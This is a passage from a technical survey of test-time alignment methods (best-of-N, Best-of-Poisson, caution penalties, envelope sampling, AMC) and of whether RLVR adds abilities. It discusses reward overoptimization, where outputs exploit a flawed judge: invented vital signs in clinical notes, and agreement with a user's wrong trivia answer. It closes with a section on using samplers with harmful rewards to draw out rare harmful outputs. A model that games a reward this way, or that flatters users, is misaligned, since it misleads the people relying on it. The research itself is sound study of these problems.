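| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
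| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The chi-squared penalty prevents the loss with the weakest reward model on GSM8K. In the other settings, many of the differences are within statistical error. The comparison also gives the chi-squared method an advantage, because it has a tuned setting while best-of-N runs at a fixed and very large $N$. Sriraman and Block observe that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ mostly did better than the chi-squared method in these experiments.

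### The same question judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block think the theory is too pessimistic about best-of-N because it measures errors by their size. They measure how often a reward model misranks a pair of ordinary responses, counting half an error when only one of the two rewards has a tie. In the toy problem, this pairwise error is about 0.0012. Raising the flawed solution's score to 30 would leave it unchanged but increase the mean squared error from 0.009 to 0.9.

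With this measure, the regret in win rate has two parts. One is the share of the competitor's probability that $N$ samples cannot reach, and the other is the pairwise error multiplied by $N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do much better in the worst case than the best compromise between the two, so best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is nearly optimal. The second part still grows with $N$, so too many samples do harm, as Huang and colleagues also found.

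Their variant that returns a random member of the top $1/M$ of the samples avoids this. It never multiplies a trajectory's probability by much more than $M$, so the pairwise error is multiplied by $M$ however large $N$ is. In the toy problem with many samples, it succeeds 99.5% of the time at $M=5$ and 90% at $M=100$, but at $M=1{,}000$ it returns only the flawed solution, so the choice of $M$ still matters. They also prove that, for any factor $c$, there is a problem where the chi-squared method's win-rate regret is at least $c$ times this variant's, even with the best $\gamma$.

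The choice of analysis depends on how much harm a rare failure can do. If one response in a hundred gives dangerous medical advice, the win rate falls by at most one percentage point, however serious the harm. In the worst cases behind Huang and colleagues' result, a few improbable outputs likewise have a strong effect on the average reward. The win rate is easier to defend when no single response can do that much harm.

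### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues ask what shape the curve of true reward can take as selection gets stronger. They replace each score by its percentile $u$, which has density $Nu^{N-1}$ under best-of-N, and average the true reward $r_t(u)$ at each percentile:

$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

They list four possible shapes for $f$: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise ("reward grokking"). They prove that $f$ has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward.

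This claim is false as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 up to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, 1 up to the 99.999th, and 0 above that. The success rate of best-of-N is then 90% at $N=1$, 5% at $N=50$, 94% at $N=5{,}000$ and 37% at $N=100{,}000$. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with $N$.

The conclusion does hold if the true reward rises to a single peak along the ranking and then falls. For densities like $Nu^{N-1}$, and for the exponential target, the curve $f$ crosses any given level no more often than $r_t$ does, so a single-peaked $r_t$ can't produce a second peak in $f$. The toy problem satisfies the condition because ordinary wrong solutions rank at the bottom, correct ones above them and the flawed one at the top. This section's first two tables therefore each have one peak.

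As $N$ grows, best-of-N returns only outputs from the very top of the ranking, so its true reward approaches theirs. If those outputs are worse than what a moderate $N$ returns, the true reward must eventually fall.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant of best-of-N that needs only one setting and comes closer to the exponential target. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, generates $n'+1$ samples, and returns the one with the highest score. The probability that all the samples fall below percentile $u$ is

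$$u\,\mathbb{E}\big[u^{n'}\big]=u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$$

and differentiating gives the density $(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$. Apart from the slowly varying factor $1+\mu u$, this is an exponential in the percentile.

In numerical calculations with uniformly distributed scores, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum for the same average score. At an average percentile of 0.8, the minimum is 0.617 nats, compared with 0.618 for Best-of-Poisson and 0.636 for best-of-4, but Best-of-Poisson uses 4.7 samples on average. The gain over best-of-N is therefore small, and Best-of-Poisson approximates the target distribution for percentiles rather than for the original scores.

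Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself. In the toy problem, its success rate falls from 94% with an average of 16 samples to 37% with an average of 1,000, much like that of best-of-N.

HedgeTune chooses the setting. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, perhaps from a more expensive judge. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and searches for the point where the derivative of the expected true reward is zero. For best-of-N, the condition is

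$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

which gives $N=24$ in the toy problem. For soft best-of-N, the setting is right when the true reward and the percentile are uncorrelated among the selected outputs, since stronger selection then brings no further gain.

In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. But the tuning method can return the worst setting when the true reward is like the one in the counterexample, because the derivative is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The method also can't avoid errors that are missing from its samples. A set of 1,000 ordinary samples from the toy problem misses the flawed solution 37% of the time, and larger $N$ would then always appear better.

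### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

The chi-squared method penalizes a shift toward rare outputs without checking whether the reward model is reliable on them. Yu and colleagues instead estimate the reliability of each score. Their method, called caution, selects the solution with the highest value of

$$\hat r(s)-\lambda\,\|P(s)-T(s)\|^2$$

Here $T(s)$ is the reward model's internal representation of the solution at some layer, and $P$ is a small network trained to predict that representation on the language model's ordinary solutions. The prediction error is low for familiar text and high for unusual text, on which the reward model has probably had less relevant training. The idea comes from exploration methods in reinforcement learning that reward an agent for reaching states with high prediction error, but caution penalizes high error instead.

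Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K and tested it on two other benchmarks as well. Each entry shows the highest accuracy over all $N$ and then the accuracy at $N=512$, in percent:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

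On GSM8K, the combination improves the peak by about 3 points and prevents most of the decline. On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty works better without the reward model, so the reward model's preferences do more harm than good there.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, apparently because it lacked the required answer format. For another problem, a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. The MATH-500 accuracies are also very low. The best is about half of what a smaller Llama model achieved with single answers in Puri and colleagues' experiments. Many solutions may therefore have failed on format, which a measure of familiarity can detect without evaluating the mathematics.

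Accuracy depends on which representation the predictor has to match. When it had to match a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at $N=512$ was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty strength. A more accurate predictor was not better, because it also predicted unusual text well. The method also penalizes correct solutions that are unusual, since the penalty cannot distinguish an original argument from an exploit.

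### Finding the errors before optimizing

The remaining option is to repair the reward, which is difficult because the errors that matter are rare in ordinary output. If experts label ten ordinary solutions in the toy problem, there is a 1% chance that one of them is the flawed solution, whereas almost all of ten solutions drawn from the exponential target at $\beta=0.25$ will be the flawed one.

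Dandapanthula and colleagues develop this into envelope sampling, a way of choosing which outputs experts should label. It starts from the set of all rewards within a given distance of the current judge. Each reward $f$ in the set has its own exponential target $\pi_f$, and the method samples outputs with probability proportional to

$$\max_f\,\pi_f(s)$$

The method is likely to select an output for labeling if at least one plausible correction of the judge would make that output common. It draws outputs from the current judge's target distribution and accepts the less probable ones more often. Labeling samples directly from that distribution can miss some errors when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts, because the most overrated kind dominates the samples.

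They tested the method on clinical notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. The judge rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A language model revised the judge's scoring instructions after seeing eight notes with reference scores, and the researchers then trained the note-writing model against the revised judge. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the reference scores in place of physicians:

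| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Ordinary samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A second experiment had no training step, so it tests the target distribution directly. A model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could compute the exponential target exactly, at a tilt temperature of 0.25. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time on its own and 37.7% of the time under the judge's target. Replacing the judge's scores with true ones on 256 ordinary samples left the error above 33%, because nearly all of those samples were correct answers. Doing the same on 256 envelope samples reduced the error to 2.1%.

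Labeling every possible answer took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. The method's theory requires the true reward to lie within the chosen distance of the judge, and this usually cannot be verified. An error outside that range may still go unlabeled, particularly if it is also rare under the judge's target.

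## Test-time alignment compared with training on the same reward

One can train a model on a reward and then sample from it as usual, or leave the weights unchanged and apply the reward during generation. If the training objective includes a KL penalty, both methods have the same target distribution, $\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues identified such training as variational inference. They match generation-time methods with Monte Carlo sampling, the other main family of Bayesian methods, which draws from the posterior without representing it.

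Training does most of its computation in advance. Afterward, each answer takes one ordinary sample, but a single set of weights has to approximate a different target for every prompt. Suppose training could change how often the toy model opens with the substitution (B) but not how it finishes. At $\beta=0.5$, the best such model under $J$ opens with B 40% of the time and succeeds 30% of the time, while the target succeeds 65% of the time. More training would not close this gap. Soft best-of-N with the original weights already succeeds 60% of the time with 16 samples and gets closer to the target with more, but it has to draw those samples for every prompt.

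### Distilling samples into the weights

Developers can combine the two approaches by running a sampler on training prompts and training the model to imitate the results. Supervised training on samples from $\pi^*$ minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the trained model, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$. When the target is conditioned on success, the reinforcement learning divergence is infinite for any model that is ever wrong. The imitation divergence stays finite, so a model can learn from correct samples without having to be perfect.

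Several methods distill best-of-N in a similar way, including Sessa and colleagues' BOND. In the toy problem, a student that matched best-of-16 exactly would succeed 97% of the time with a single sample.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, did the same with power sampling. They ran Karan and Du's sampler on 500 training problems, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the solutions, and measured the percentage correct on MATH500:

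| Model | Ordinary sampling | Token temperature 0.25 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Distilled | 64.3 | 72.2 | not reported |

With ordinary sampling, the distilled model keeps about two thirds of power sampling's gain. The original model gains more than that from a lower token temperature, which requires no extra compute. The distilled model at a lower temperature roughly matches power sampling. If Karan and Du's estimate that power sampling uses 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling holds here, the distilled model saves enough tokens over about 560 answers to offset those used to generate the 500 training solutions, not counting the compute for fine-tuning.

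For a right-or-wrong reward, the student's success rate can fall below the teacher's by at most the total variation distance between their output distributions. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats limits this drop to 10 percentage points. Such a small divergence is hard to achieve for a solution of several hundred tokens, since it allows an average of only a few hundred-thousandths of a nat per token.

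### Training on the problem at hand

Test-time training updates the model's weights while it works on a problem, using its own attempts and the rewards they receive. AlphaProof, the first AI system to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning this way. Like sampling, this takes extra computation for each problem, but it also makes the model better at proposing solutions to that problem.

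Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, ask when test-time training can beat sampling with fixed weights. They assume that scores for partial texts are within a constant factor of the true values. Under this assumption, the best Markov chain and particle methods need roughly $T^2$ queries for a text of $T$ tokens. The researchers prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, which settles a question that Hayes and Sinclair posed in 2010.

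This limit no longer applies if the target is known to belong to a set $\mathcal F$ of candidate distributions, such as those a network can represent as its weights vary. The number of queries then grows as $T\sqrt{\log|\mathcal F|}$, again up to logarithmic factors and constants. With a million candidates, the square root is about 3.7, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes thousands of queries instead of a million.

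The saving comes from eliminating candidates. The algorithm starts by sampling from the average of all the candidates. Let $R$ be the factor within which the scores are accurate. If the scores give some partial text at least $2R$ times its probability under the average, every candidate consistent with the scores must give that text at least twice the average probability. At most half the candidates can meet this condition, and the algorithm discards the rest. It then samples from the average of the remaining candidates. This resembles test-time training, which samples from a model after updating its weights.

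This result concerns the number of queries, not total computation. The algorithm has to list every candidate, which is impossible when the candidates are settings of a neural network's weights. The result therefore gives a reason why test-time training can help, but it does not prove that the gradient-based methods in use achieve the same saving.

### Models behind an interface

A customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface usually can't train it by reinforcement learning. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead applies a particle method, AMC, to such models when they act as agents, taking actions in an environment and reading its responses. AMC needs only samples from the agent. A separate small model, trained on the agent's past trajectories, predicts future reward, and its predictions set the resampling weights. AMC resamples only once or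 twice per task, at steps chosen for each environment.

They tested it on three simulated environments: shopping on a website, elementary science experiments and crafting items as in Minecraft. Each score is the average reward, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and for 15 trajectories it is the reward of the best one:

| Environment and agent | One attempt | Best-of-15 | AMC, 15 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
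| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop, GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Plain best-of-15 accounts for most of the improvement. AMC does better than best-of-15 in five rows and worse in the last. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the strong agent's attempts in that row were too similar for the small model to rank, and that resampling therefore removed good trajectories.

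The more direct test against training used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for AMC and for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in Karan and Du's comparison. Both worked on SciWorld, and both "best of" rows choose by the environment's reward, as AMC does:

| Method | Score | Training cost | Cost of running the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one attempt | 0.182 | $395 | $5 |
| GRPO, best of 5 | 0.185 | $395 | $12 |
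| GRPO, best of 20 | 0.187 | $395 | $50 |
| AMC, 5 particles | 0.133 | $148 | $47 |
| AMC, 20 particles | 0.216 | $148 | $211 |

GRPO performs better than AMC with five trajectories but worse with 20. AMC initially uses less total compute, but by the second run of the evaluation, AMC with 20 particles has used more than the GRPO model making single attempts. Sampling therefore requires less compute than training for a task that comes up a few times, but more for one that comes up constantly.

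In the table, nineteen additional attempts add only 0.005 to the GRPO model's score because its attempts have become nearly interchangeable. AMC's samples are more diverse, so it still gains a lot from additional particles.

In another comparison, AMC with GPT-5.1 and five particles scored 0.518, against 0.190 for the best of five attempts by a GRPO-trained 7-billion-parameter model. This mostly shows the benefit of using a stronger model. AMC also used the environment's true reward to choose the final trajectory in these experiments. Many real tasks don't provide that reward, so AMC would have to return the trajectory with the largest weight, which depends on the small model's predictions. Running 20 copies of a task and discarding 19 would also cause harm if the agent were spending real money instead of shopping in a simulation.

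In theory, the two methods also have different targets unless the environment's responses are predictable. Hwang and colleagues include those responses in the prior, so their target makes lucky responses more likely, which is the problem Levine described for random environments. Training, by contrast, can change only the agent's actions. Even when the responses are predictable, picking the single highest-reward trajectory departs from the shared target.

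### When the reward changes

Sampling is most convenient when the reward changes often. If one user wants brief answers and another wants every step explained, best-of-N can use a different reward for each request with the same model weights. Training would need separate model weights for each preference, or a model trained to take the preference as an input. A sampler can also combine goals by multiplying their weights $\phi$, which in the exponential form means adding their $r/\beta$ terms.

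*Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) combines goals in this way for models that answer questions about images. Its method starts from the power distribution, which can favor text that sounds likely but has no basis in the image. The target therefore reduces the probability of words that would be more likely under the model without the image. Two further factors penalize uncertain text and discourage repetition and stopping too early. Adjusting or removing any of these factors doesn't require retraining the model.

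Methods that score unfinished responses are less convenient, because each new reward needs a new value function. For AMC, that meant collecting trajectories and training a model for about $150. Someone whose reward changes with every request would do better with a method that scores only finished responses, such as best-of-N or QAlign.

### The limit that both share

Reweighting can't produce a trajectory to which the reference model gives zero probability. This alone seldom rules anything out, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability. But many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step, which removes some trajectories entirely. The others remain possible but may be too rare to sample in practice.

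Training has the same difficulty. GRPO draws a group of solutions to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a correct solution only 0.8% of the time. In the other groups every reward is zero, so the model learns nothing from the comparison.

Training has one way around this that a sampler with fixed weights lacks. Learning to solve easier problems may make a correct solution to a harder one more likely, because the same weights handle both. Researchers have long disagreed about how much this helps in practice. Developers can also train on solutions from elsewhere, such as a stronger model's output.

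### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong checker, known as RLVR, mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They compared Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after RLVR. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual reasoning.

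A small example shows how the pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 26% to 48%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%. The paper's training runs showed the same pattern, with single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rising from 26.1% to 42.5% as pass@256 steadily declined.

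With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one correct solution with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found that the original model assigned high per-token probability to the trained model's solutions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems, and because a long text can have high per-token probability yet almost never appear in full.

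For comparison, they tested a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The distilled model beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Unlike distilling a model's own samples, this kind of distillation adds information from outside the model.

The crossing curves can't come from $\pi^*$ itself. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the exponential target solves it with probability

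$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

This is never smaller than $p$, so an exact sampler's pass@k would be at least as high as the original model's on every problem, for every $k$. A trained model that can no longer solve problems its starting model could solve has therefore not matched the target distribution.

One reason is that practical training often uses little or no KL penalty. Yue and colleagues left it out of their runs, following two earlier recipes. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favors one mixture of correct solutions over another, so which ones survive depends on the path training happens to take. In a simplified model of reasoning, Bu and colleagues prove that such training eventually drives the probability of valid but rare chains of reasoning toward zero, because common steps lead to success more often and gain probability faster. They also prove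 that a KL penalty helps preserve the rare chains.

A penalty by itself may not be enough. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. With a right-or-wrong reward, a $\beta$ this small makes the target almost identical to the reference model conditioned on success, which would solve every problem the reference model has any chance of solving. Training evidently did not reach that target.

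### The replies and the evidence in late 2026

Some later experiments found that RLVR does add solutions. Tomihari and Sato cite ProRL (2025), in which models trained for much longer than usual outperformed their starting models even with many attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more stopped being solvable, so the total fell and did not show the gains.

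Such counts need care because a problem the model can already solve may go unsolved by chance. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of being solved in a fresh set of 256 without any training. A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. When training used only problems with no correct solution in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

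Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found the same dependence on the choice of problems. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 512 steps on different parts of the MATH dataset and measured pass@128:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
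| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems gave small gains on two benchmarks and a small loss on the third, while the other choices lowered all three scores. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the original could not, but forgot how to solve enough easy ones that its overall score fell. They use this result to reconcile the earlier findings, arguing that the gains are visible on unfamiliar tasks because a model has little to forget there, while in mathematics, where it already does well, the losses hide them.

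RLVR seems to adjust what the model already represents instead of building new representations, which may explain why hard problems improve so slowly. A linear approximation around the starting weights predicted the behavior of RLVR-trained models almost perfectly, with KL divergences of 0.04 to 0.13 nats. For models trained on worked solutions, the divergences were 12.7 and 17.9 nats. However, the comparison did not hold the amount or kind of training data constant, so the algorithm may not be the only cause of the difference.

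The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning after supervised training on worked solutions raised pass@1 but had little benefit at larger $k$. When applied directly to a partly pretrained model, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@32 is a much easier test than pass@256, but the result suggests that some of the apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from what the model had learned beforehand.

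Other 2026 work supports the original claim. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' outputs without reshaping their internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traced the losses to problems that a model solves only with repeated sampling, where finite groups of samples are least reliable. It proposes keeping the model near its original distribution on those problems and training it on the reward for the rest. Karan and Du's finding that power sampling comes close to GRPO with no training also supports the claim.

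The evidence no longer supports the claim that RLVR never adds solutions, but in most of these experiments it still does more to concentrate probability on existing ones. The experiments cover open models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly with short training runs, and may not generalize to the much larger runs at leading companies. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a new ability. Raising a success rate from one in a million to one in two is only reweighting under the formula for $\pi^*$, but anyone using the model would call it a new ability.

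### Safety when the weights stay fixed

Test-time alignment affects only the outputs that pass through the sampler. Anyone who runs the same weights without the sampler gets the reference model, including whatever behavior the reward was supposed to suppress. This matters most if a company publishes the weights or someone steals them. Even in normal use, a sampler that runs out of budget may have to return an ordinary sample from the reference model, unless its operator has set it to return nothing.

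Training puts the change into the weights, along with the reward's mistakes, so both apply wherever the weights run. If a reward model turns out to overrate confident medical advice, a developer who trained on it has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. A developer who used it only for sampling can replace it, and the next answer will follow the new reward. Distilling the samples into the weights removes this option. A developer who samples can also keep the rejected candidates and their scores to check what the reward favors. But a learned reward model is a neural network, so people can test its scores more easily than they can understand the reasons for them.

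Keeping the weights fixed also prevents side effects on other tasks. A sampler for mathematics can't make the model forget how to write code or weaken its refusals elsewhere, whereas training in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments caused forgetting even within mathematics.

People with bad intentions can use the same flexibility. A customer can run AMC without the cooperation of the company that runs the model, and could supply a reward for harmful output as easily as one for successful shopping. Best-of-1,000 can raise the frequency of a one-in-a-million response to at most one in a thousand. Resampling partway through can exceed this limit because it can favor the same attempt several times in a row. The company can counter this by filtering each response before returning it and by watching for customers who send the same request hundreds of times.
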